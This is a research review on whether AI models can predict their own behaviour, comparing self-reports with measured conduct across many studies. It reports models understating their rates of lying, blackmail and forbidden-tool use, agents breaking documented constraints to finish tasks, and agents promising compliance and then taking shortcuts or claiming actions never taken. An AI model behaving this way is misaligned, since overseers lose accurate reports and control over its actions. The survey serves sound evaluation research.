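Privileged access matters more to a developer choosing between asking the model and asking an outsider. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, someone who reads a thermometer and correctly reports their own fever isn't introspecting, because anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

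Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance or than other models' judgments of the same sentences. This is weak evidence about whether models know their own habits, because the surrounding software applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network may have no direct information about it.

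*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested a more practical skill, predicting which answers are correct, and also got a negative result. With or without fine-tuning, models were not consistently better at predicting this for their own answers than for other models' answers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied Binder's control to behavior found mostly in real user conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. The models' predictions improved considerably, even on conversations from a different source. But when the researchers trained two small models,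 Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own.

These models are small, which limits what the result can show, since Binder's weakest model had almost no advantage either. In a separate comparison, however, Karvonen and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 397 billion parameters. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no training on the larger model's behavior.

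Some recent evidence suggests that models do have privileged access to themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found models need fewer examples to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. Karvonen and colleagues also cite Li's work as evidence of privileged access when models predict whether a planted hint has influenced their answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

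### Models without special training

The engineer would probably be questioning a model that had no training in self-prediction. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested such models with a game that used two sets of questions. He told a model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict its earlier answer can avoid repeating it. In the control, he said only that the model's response had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but the effect was modest. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed, on both sets, self-prediction that other strategies, such as answering more randomly, could not explain.

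In other tests, models predict how they would respond to a changed input. *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models that did well on ordinary test questions usually did not behave as they had predicted.

Newer models still make simple mistakes of this kind. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both correctly answered with 623. Both models predicted that the addition would not change their answer, but GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent probability that its solution to a programming exercise would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

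Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate errors. Across their benchmark of nine kinds of question, current models had a limited ability to predict themselves, and more capable models were not always better at it. Further training improved overall scores and carried over to some new tasks, but the researchers did not find consistent evidence that the gains came from privileged access.

These experiments show that models can predict their own short, single answers with some accuracy, mainly when the questions resemble those used in training. Binder's models struggled to predict whether their own film reviews (under 100 words in the published example) would be favorable. The engineer wants a prediction about hundreds of actions that depend on one another.

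## Comparing what models say they would do with what they do

People who ask a model about its future behavior usually want a rate, such as how often it would delete files without permission. Experiments on single short answers cannot show whether a model can estimate such a rate. Blandfort and Pawar tested this ability on nine evaluations of behaviors ranging from giving in to a user's wrong opinion to blackmail.

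The researchers used twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six came from three more capable models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, once with written reasoning and once without. The researchers tried fifteen ways of predicting how each entry would behave. Some methods involved asking the model itself, some involved asking other models, and some relied only on measured behavior.

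With so many methods, a few would probably look good by luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore settled the wording of each method on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen expected results, and then scored the predictions once on held-out test data. Nine expectations held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures concerned two evaluations on which, in the first part of the data, models' predictions fit their own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior. This might have been mistaken for self-knowledge, but in the test data the advantage almost vanished on one evaluation and reversed on the other.

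### A model that says it never gives way

One of the nine evaluations measures how often a model abandons correct exam answers when a user challenges them. The researchers described this situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Its prediction was zero for every subject.

Llama did give way, and more often in some subjects than in others. The researchers next showed it the exact questions and asked it to predict its behavior on each. Its predictions now had a correlation of +0.20 with its measured rates. The average rate at which the other models gave way was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.37.

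### What each comparison rules out

The same pattern appeared across the whole study. Each figure below is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
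| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A separate analyst model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Average of their rates | +0.53 |

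The models gave much the same answers when the researchers repeated the questions, so random answering does not explain the correlation of +0.04. The models might also have imagined situations unlike those in the tests. Showing them the exact items largely removes that possibility, at least for tests with a single exchange, and it raised the correlation to +0.24. That is still less than a third of what a perfect forecaster could have achieved given the measurement noise.

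The rise to +0.24 could reflect something other than self-knowledge, since anyone who reads an exam question can guess whether an AI system is likely to waver on it. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar used a generic-subject question, giving models the same items but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do. These answers predicted the models' own behavior about as well, with a correlation of +0.28. The difference is within the margin of error, and any advantage from asking a model about itself is at most about 0.03.

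A model could, however, answer the generic question by imagining what it would do itself, so the generic answers would also contain self-knowledge. The researchers rewrote the surrounding instructions to remove the word "you", which made no detectable difference when models saw the exact items. They also compared each model's self-predictions with every other model's behavior. If a model's predictions drew on knowledge of its own tendencies, they should have matched its own behavior best. The average correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior.

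The figure of +0.35 for other models' answers may partly reflect averaging, which tends to cancel some of the errors in individual forecasts. A group could therefore beat the model's own forecast even if no single member did. The one-to-one comparison avoids this problem, and a model's own answers still had almost no advantage there.

Claude Sonnet 4, the analyst model, predicted a model's behavior from its measured record better than the model itself did from the same record, but perhaps only because Sonnet 4 was better at reading records. To check this, the researchers had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. On average, the models predicted their own behavior (+0.24) about as well as that of the others (+0.25). A developer with such a record therefore has no particular reason to give it to the model it describes rather than to another competent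 model.

### Where there was most to know

If every model behaved alike, self-knowledge would add nothing to a prediction based on other models. To estimate how much of a model's behavior was specific to it, Blandfort and Pawar correlated its measured rates with the average rates of the other models. They divided this correlation, r, by c, the highest correlation that noise would allow, and calculated 1 − (r/c)². If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, 56 percent of the reliable variation would be specific to that model. This is an upper limit on what a model could report, since some of that variation may be impossible for a model to know about itself.

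The share was about 4 percent for exam accuracy, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects. It was about 97 percent for an evaluation in which the model plays an airline's customer service agent. The model has a policy of about 1,300 words to follow, and a customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The booking software does not stop the model from giving in. The table lists the evaluations roughly from most to least model-specific, except for the last, for which the researchers did not report a share. The predictions in the table come from models that saw the test items.

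| Behavior | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models' average behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a forbidden booking change | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Handing the airline customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
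| Giving way to a user's wrong answer | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

The two airline rows are only an apparent exception. Models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior better than their answers about AI agents in general, and individual differences there were large. But other models' answers about themselves predicted that behavior about as well (+0.24 for booking changes and +0.21 for handing over the customer), so the advantage did not depend on asking the model whose behavior was being predicted. Each of these correlations also covers only seven conditions.

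Demographic bias provides a cleaner test, because about 76 percent of the variation was specific to the model and the model had to predict only a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general predicted its behavior equally well. After allowing for what other models' behavior explained, self-predictions from the exact items still correlated with actual behavior, at +0.15 for demographic bias and +0.21 for giving way to users. This might reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, or the model might have read the items in a way that the other models in the sample did not, and the results do not show which.

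### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did reliably change the level of its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models that saw only a description gave figures 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher figures, so they were not just favoring low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory. But they had correctly predicted in advance that models answering from a description would understate their measured rates.

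Asking models what AI agents in general would do, instead of what they themselves would do, reduced the average understatement across all the evaluations from 19 points to 7. But the typical error, ignoring direction, was slightly larger, at 27 points compared with 25. The more flattering answer was sometimes more accurate. When the behavior was choosing a wrong answer to earn a higher score, models' predictions about themselves from a description were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high as forecasts of their own behavior.

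Models may also give a different kind of answer when the question is about themselves. In a test of wording on the smaller models, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when the researchers changed only the subject of the question to typical assistants. The researchers think "would you" prompts a model to state a policy ("I would not"), while a question about typical assistants prompts it to estimate a frequency. The engineer's model may have been stating a policy when it said it would always ask first.

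Other results look more like reluctance to admit something. Given a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the wrong answer to earn more points in 75 percent of cases. When the researchers explained precisely what they were measuring, its prediction fell to zero. They also tried a technique from opinion surveys, in which respondents say only how many behaviors on a list apply to them, so that nobody has to admit to a particular one. The smaller models' predictions under this technique did not correlate with their behavior. When the researchers used slang and reassured the models that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave informative answers about forbidden tools, but the other models they tried did not. Some models may therefore be withholding something, but that does not seem to explain the overall result.

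When given a description of the forbidden-tool evaluation and asked what they would do, all the models said they would never use the forbidden tool. This was correct in all ten test conditions for GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The other models understated their rates of use by 42 percentage points on average. The study's averages exclude the models that never misbehaved, for which "never" was the right answer. Including them would make the models' predictions look more accurate but would not make the models look more self-aware, because the models that were wrong gave the same answer.

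### More capable models

Blandfort and Pawar found that larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior than smaller ones. They could compare the two groups fairly only on four single-exchange evaluations, because several of the most capable models hardly ever misbehaved on the agent evaluations. On those four, the correlation between what models predicted from a description and what they did was only 0.02 higher for the larger models. The margin of error ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

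The larger models reached +0.36 when they saw the exact items, and the smaller ones reached +0.32. Asking the larger models about AI agents in general worked just as well, and their self-predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as closely as their own. Written reasoning helped two of the three larger models predict themselves from the items, but it also improved their answers to the generic question, so any gain seems to come from a better understanding of AI assistants as a group.

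### Weak self-prediction is not the same as decay

These results come close to the engineer's problem, since they show that self-predictions were weak in the situations tested. But the study never compares a familiar version of a situation with a changed one, so it doesn't show whether accurate self-predictions become inaccurate when the situation changes, which is what matters most to her.

The agent evaluations don't cleanly provide that comparison. For models that saw the exact items, the figures in the table average about +0.31 across the five single-exchange evaluations and +0.14 across the four that involve agents, but the two groups also measure different behaviors, some with very few conditions. On the agent tasks, the model sees only the opening state and must guess the rest, whereas an exam question contains everything the model needs. The average for the generic question drops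 similarly, from about +0.37 to +0.16, which suggests that the agent tasks were harder for anyone to forecast.

Asking for a single number may also hide some of what a model can predict about its behavior. The engineer's model might be able to report that it asks first unless its instructions are hundreds of steps back, but a single percentage would omit that condition. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge this limit, and that models may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Their evaluations are public, so the models may have been trained on text about them. If this has any effect, it should make prediction easier.

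Instead of asking a model what it would do, developers can test it on invented scenarios that resemble the real one. The researchers had another model write such scenarios from the same descriptions, and measured how each model behaved in them. Behavior in the invented scenarios predicted behavior in the original evaluations poorly, with an average correlation of +0.14, although the correlation was +0.56 for the evaluation that includes blackmail. Showing the scenario writer the original prompts lowered that correlation to +0.27. The resulting scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. So developers can't assume that a simulated test will be more informative than a self-prediction, even if the test looks realistic.

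### Preferences that carry over into advice

Other researchers have found that models' statements can predict their behavior very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models every possible pair from a list of 72 organizations and other entities. They asked which of the two the model preferred and, in separate queries, which one a user should donate to. The rankings built from these two sets of answers had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

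The models also refused to give donation advice more often when it concerned entities they liked less. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, and their earlier answers were not in their context. But the statement and the behavior were nearly the same judgment, since ranking one charity above another is close to recommending it. The models were also told, in the request for advice, that the decision was subjective. Slama and colleagues think this may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

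The link weakened when the behavior was less like the question. The researchers gave the models reading comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for its least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for its most preferred, a difference a user would not notice.

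A model's preferences can be stable without reliably predicting what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single consistent ranking could predict 94.4 percent of seven models' further choices between outcomes, on subjects such as religion and government policy. But based on its behavioral experiments, it also reported a gap between those preferences and what models do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used the estimates to predict their choices in the final round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

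The question format can also create or hide agreement. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflicted. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one value every time, the correlation between its stated ranking and the ranking implied by its actions was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" about the values, and the researchers ranked only its definite answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The model's behavior in the dilemmas had not changed; the first correlation was low partly because the researchers had forced it to state preferences it barely had.

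When the dilemmas allowed the same neutral answers, many models declined to choose so often that their correlation fell close to zero or below it. An agent in the middle of a task may not be able to decline, since it must either delete the folder or leave it. The version closest to real use is therefore the one in which a model can express uncertainty beforehand but has to act later. In that version, more capable models tended to show better agreement, though only 16 models had a capability score. This does not contradict the lack of improvement that Blandfort and Pawar found, because better agreement could come from a better general understanding of how AI assistants choose.

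### When the answer is no longer in view

A statement can also predict behavior because the model reads it before acting. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separated this effect from a lasting tendency by testing 11 models in two ways. The models answered a questionnaire and then did a task, either in the same conversation or in a new one with no record of the answers.

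They used two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. The other, based on the theory of planned behavior from psychology, asked about a particular action in a particular setting, such as whether someone intends to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while the correlation for personality traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

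The personality scores predicted almost nothing about behavior, even in the same conversation. Their best correlations on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were about +0.07, which could have been chance. The specific questions predicted behavior much better, but the benefit did not always carry over to a new conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
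| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On sycophancy, the models described themselves fairly consistently in both versions (their answers correlated at +0.59), but their behavior in one version was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire in the context had influenced how the models behaved. The models' answers had seemed to predict their behavior because both were responses to the same text. Bias, by contrast, was almost identical across conversations (+0.98), and the link between answers and behavior remained, although it was negative. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped responses, so these statements are informative only to someone who already knows that the relationship is negative.

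Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between stated intentions and behavior in separate conversations. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Both results can hold because the studies compared different things. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the model's settings and instructions, and looked at whether runs with stronger stated intentions also showed more of the matching behavior. Blandfort and Pawar looked at whether the model's predictions identified the subjects in which it was more likely to give way.

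The researchers wrote 30 different personas into the models' instructions. This generally made the models' answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but no model that had lost the link regained it. Reminding a model of what it has said about itself doesn't reliably make it act that way either. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas, a few models acted more in line with their rankings, but many acted less so.

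### Why some statements predict behavior

The positive results mostly come from questions that are close to the behavior. Preferring a charity is close to recommending it, and intending to play a card game cautiously is closer to cautious play than a general trait like conscientiousness is. But close questions don't always produce accurate predictions. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study saw the exact items they would be tested on, and their predictions reached only +0.24. They had to predict rates of behavior, much of it discreditable, whereas ranking charities doesn't involve estimating how often a model will do something or reporting discreditable behavior.

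The accuracy of a model's statement also depends on whether the behavior is stable enough to predict. A statement can match a tendency that reappears in every new conversation, like the implicit bias that Kocielnik and colleagues measured, but it has nothing fixed to match when the tendency depends on the surrounding text. None of the conditions that favored accurate statements holds in the engineer's case. She asks her question in one conversation and runs the job in another, and she asks about a behavior that the model probably tends to deny and that may depend on how full its context is.

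The positive studies also do not test whether other models' statements would have predicted a model's behavior just as well, which was the comparison that gave the strongest evidence against self-knowledge in the negative study. This could matter a great deal for preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, and found that all of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. If models also largely agree about charities, one model's stated ranking might predict another's donation advice nearly as well as the other model's own ranking does. The ranking would still be useful for forecasting, but it would be little evidence of whether the model knows itself.

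For agents, the evidence on preferences is limited and mixed. Slama and colleagues gave their models 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges, again with a donation depending on success, and found no sign that models did better when the donation went to an entity they preferred. They tested only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, and they warn that they could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in an agent task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences may therefore affect how long an agent keeps trying even where success rates show no difference, and checking only whether the task was finished would miss this effect.

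## Experiments with agents: long tasks and new tools

As in the earlier deletion example, a model that takes a harmful step in 1 percent of its decisions has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one in 200 decisions, if the decisions are independent. The chance passes 50 percent at the 69th decision. For the chance over all 200 to be only 1 percent, the model's rate of harmful steps would have to be about 1 in 20,000. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, the engineer would need to see roughly 60,000 decisions without a lapse, and her fifty short jobs contain far fewer.

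Counting by decision and counting by task can give opposite impressions of the same system. *SafeManip* (2026) tested models that control robots, which are not language-model agents but can be measured in the same two ways. The share of runs with at least one safety violation rose from 12 percent on single-action tasks to 60 percent on long ones, but the robots' exposure to unsafe states per risky event fell as tasks grew longer.

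### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 87 percent figure assumes a constant risk. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, likewise suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need. An agent that succeeds on half of all hour-long tasks would then succeed on 80 percent of tasks about a third as long.

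By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why the usual data cannot settle this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents soon fail the hard ones, so the agents still working after an hour mostly have easy tasks. The average risk then seems to fall with time even if the risk within each task is constant. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, so the engineer would learn more from running one long job twenty times than from running twenty different jobs once each.

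An average can be just as misleading about conduct. Suppose her model is harmless in nine jobs out of ten but takes a harmful step in 10 percent of its decisions in the tenth. Its average rate is still 1 percent, but the chance that a 200-decision job contains a harmful step is about 10 percent, rather than the 87 percent it would be if each decision independently carried a 1 percent risk.

Coding agents seem to behave somewhat like this. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions that developers had written for their agents against the code the agents produced. In these checks, the agents always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions, never followed 37.3 percent, and followed the other 8.3 percent some of the time. An instruction that applied only once had to count as always or never followed, so the split may be less sharp than it looks. Still, an agent that said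 "I follow most of my instructions" would be right, but its developer would not learn from this which ones it ignores.

Lapses may also cluster within a task, because one mistake can make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this effect even when researchers gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the independence formula on 23,392 runs by ten models and concluded that reliability decays faster than the formula predicts. The results for one model, Qwen3 30B, fit that conclusion. It completed 75.8 percent of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33 percent (0.758 to the fourth power) for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2 percent of those. Averaged over all ten models, however, success fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, compared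 with a prediction of about 34 percent.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that break a safety constraint the user gave many turns earlier. GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5 percent. They prove that a violation is almost certain eventually, even if the risk shrinks at every step, as long as the risk stays above a series of numbers whose sum grows without limit. For example, the risk could be 1 percent at the first step, a half of 1 percent at the second, a third of 1 percent at the third, and so on. Over 200 steps, however, these risks add up to a chance of only about 6 percent. The theorem describes an agent that runs forever, so it doesn't show that a violation is likely in a job that ends after six hours.

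### Forecasting success

Researchers have more often asked agents whether they will succeed than how they will behave. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed in the end. They expected the forecasts to improve as the models gained information about each task.

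All ten models overestimated their success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. At first, the Sonnet models got better at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at it. Models that reasoned before acting forecast their success no better than models that did not.

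Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, instead found that confidence fell during the work. Agents estimated the chance of success on 100 harder programming tasks at three stages. Before the work, an agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it judged the progress so far, and afterward it reviewed the finished solution. The table gives the average estimates during and after the work.

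| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence declined about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on those they failed, so the decline is weak evidence of growing insight. Confidence then jumped when the agent saw a complete solution. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent reviewing it. In one case, an agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the work and correctly named the main risk, then raised its estimate to 82 percent after reading a solution that turned out to be wrong.

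The two studies found different trends over the course of a task, possibly because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the task for forecasts, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent built on the same model. The models and tasks also differed. In both studies, seeing more of the task did not reliably improve the forecasts.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered estimates almost equally for solutions that worked (11 points) and those that failed (12 points), so a developer could get the same benefit by subtracting a constant from every estimate. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures, which suggests they noticed real faults, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

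A second opinion from another model would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Forecasting conduct

The engineer's model could correctly predict that it would free enough disk space and still delete the test results in the process. A prediction that a model will complete a task doesn't cover how it will act along the way, and sometimes completing the task conflicts with acting properly. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented constraint. Persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, raised the rate of violations from 29.2 to 58.3 percent across four models. The rate stayed high when the user said nothing,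 agreed, or expressed trust. It fell back to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

Lee and colleagues did not ask the agents for predictions. But if an agent had correctly predicted success on one of these tasks, its prediction would have implied that it would also commit a violation, even though a question about success would not mention one.

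Few experiments ask models how they behave as agents and then watch them work. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did so with 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model carried out 86 everyday tasks three times, with another model playing the user. The researchers classified each model's behavior on 23 features, such as when it asked the user questions and whether it stated its assumptions. They also asked the models how they typically behave. The models' answers matched their most common behavior on roughly half of the features.

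The models' self-descriptions were often wrong even on ordinary tasks, so a distribution shift does not explain the misses. Erratic behavior does not explain them either, because a model's profile from one set of tasks was still recognizable in another. It is harder to say how much self-knowledge the correct half represents, because guesses based on what AI agents usually do might also have matched many features.

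Asking for a commitment gives even less information. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents to commit to a policy before putting them under pressure to break it. A judge model scored the commitments from 1 to 5. Every model scored at least 4 in every condition, yet GLM then broke the policy in 6.2 percent of baseline runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 percent and Gemma in 2.9 percent. The commitments correctly predicted behavior more than nine times out of ten, but they varied too little for an operator to tell from them which runs would go wrong. The paper suggests that asking an agent to recall the policy for a specific scenario might work better, but did not test this.

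Whether an agent does what it said it would do can depend on the tools it has. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, instructed agents to open files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took a shortcut. None of the six models he tested complied under the default wording. When he removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from zero to about 75 percent. The model's weights did not change, so "I will read each file individually" was usually true with one set of tools and false with another.

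Shin argues that such gaps are inevitable when training rewards text without observing behavior. His results are more mixed, since the models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97 percent of the time. The models also made their promises in reply to an order, and a model trained to be agreeable might say "yes, I will" to almost any instruction. They might have answered differently if Shin had asked neutrally what they would do with fifty files and a batch tool.

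### Promises that were never possible

Other promises are false as soon as the agent makes them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise that the agent's tools and running time give it no way to keep. If the software runs a model only when the user writes, "I will remind you tomorrow" is empty because the model will not be running when the reminder is due. "I'll email you the summary" is empty if the agent has no email tool, and "A colleague will call you" is empty if it cannot pass a request to a human. An observer can detect all of these from the reply and the agent's configuration, without waiting to see what happens.

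Tang and colleagues sent models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. They counted a response as a failure if it made an empty promise, claimed to have done something it had not, or promised something possible but did not make the tool call needed to do it. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 percent of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. Human annotators judged some of these failures acceptable, and excluding all such cases leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5 percent.

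GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of responses because it usually declined or explained how users could set the reminder themselves. This figure may be less reliable because the same model also judged the responses.

The researchers tried three remedies on the smaller models. The figures below are failure rates, calculated from the changes they report.

| Remedy | No tools | With a scheduling tool |
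|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| State when the model runs and what it can do later | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Add explicit rules about what it may promise | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Check each reply and rewrite any that fail | 3.4% | 2.3% |

These models predicted their own behavior without being asked, because a promise to act tomorrow implies a forecast that the agent will act. They were wrong about the agent's circumstances, and a developer can correct some of these errors by adding a few facts to the instructions. But a quarter of the responses still failed with those facts included, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. The explicit rules also made models refuse more reminders that they could have set. Rewriting bad replies looks best in the table, although the same checker both identified those replies and scored the results.

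### When stated confidence does not guide action

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more likely to look up an answer when they said they were unsure of it. The researchers also inferred confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers and, for some models, from how often it repeated an answer.

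Researchers asked models how likely various future events were, then gave each model an imaginary $100, showed it the odds from a forecasting site, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that considers an event 60 percent likely should bet on it if the site's odds are 40 percent. No model picked the side implied by its own confidence more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often picked the opposite side more than half the time. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

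The models saw the market odds only when it was time to bet, and they may have changed their estimates in response. A model that moved its estimate partway toward the market's figure would bet less, but on the same side. A model that adopted the market's figure completely would have no reason to prefer either side, which could explain some of the wrong bets.

In another experiment, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool. They were told that it was reliable and that they should use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was almost no relationship. Similarly, when a user told a model that its answer was wrong, models tended to defend the answers they were more confident in, but not consistently. Across all the experiments, models with better calibrated confidence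 were hardly more consistent (an average correlation of 0.17), although seven models are too few to say much about this.

In these experiments, the models said how sure they were of an answer, and the researchers worked out what a consistent agent would do. The researchers did not ask the models to predict their own behavior. A model asked directly whether it would use the search tool might have predicted correctly, even if its behavior made little sense given its confidence.

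Barkan and colleagues found a closer link between confidence and action. They offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given the odds they stated, although those odds were too optimistic. The models gave both an estimate and a decision for each contract, so the estimate may have guided the decision, much as questionnaire answers influenced behavior when Kocielnik and colleagues tested both in the same conversation. Pal and colleagues specified an attitude to risk in the prompt, whereas Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's attitude from its decisions, which makes it easier for the decisions to look rational.

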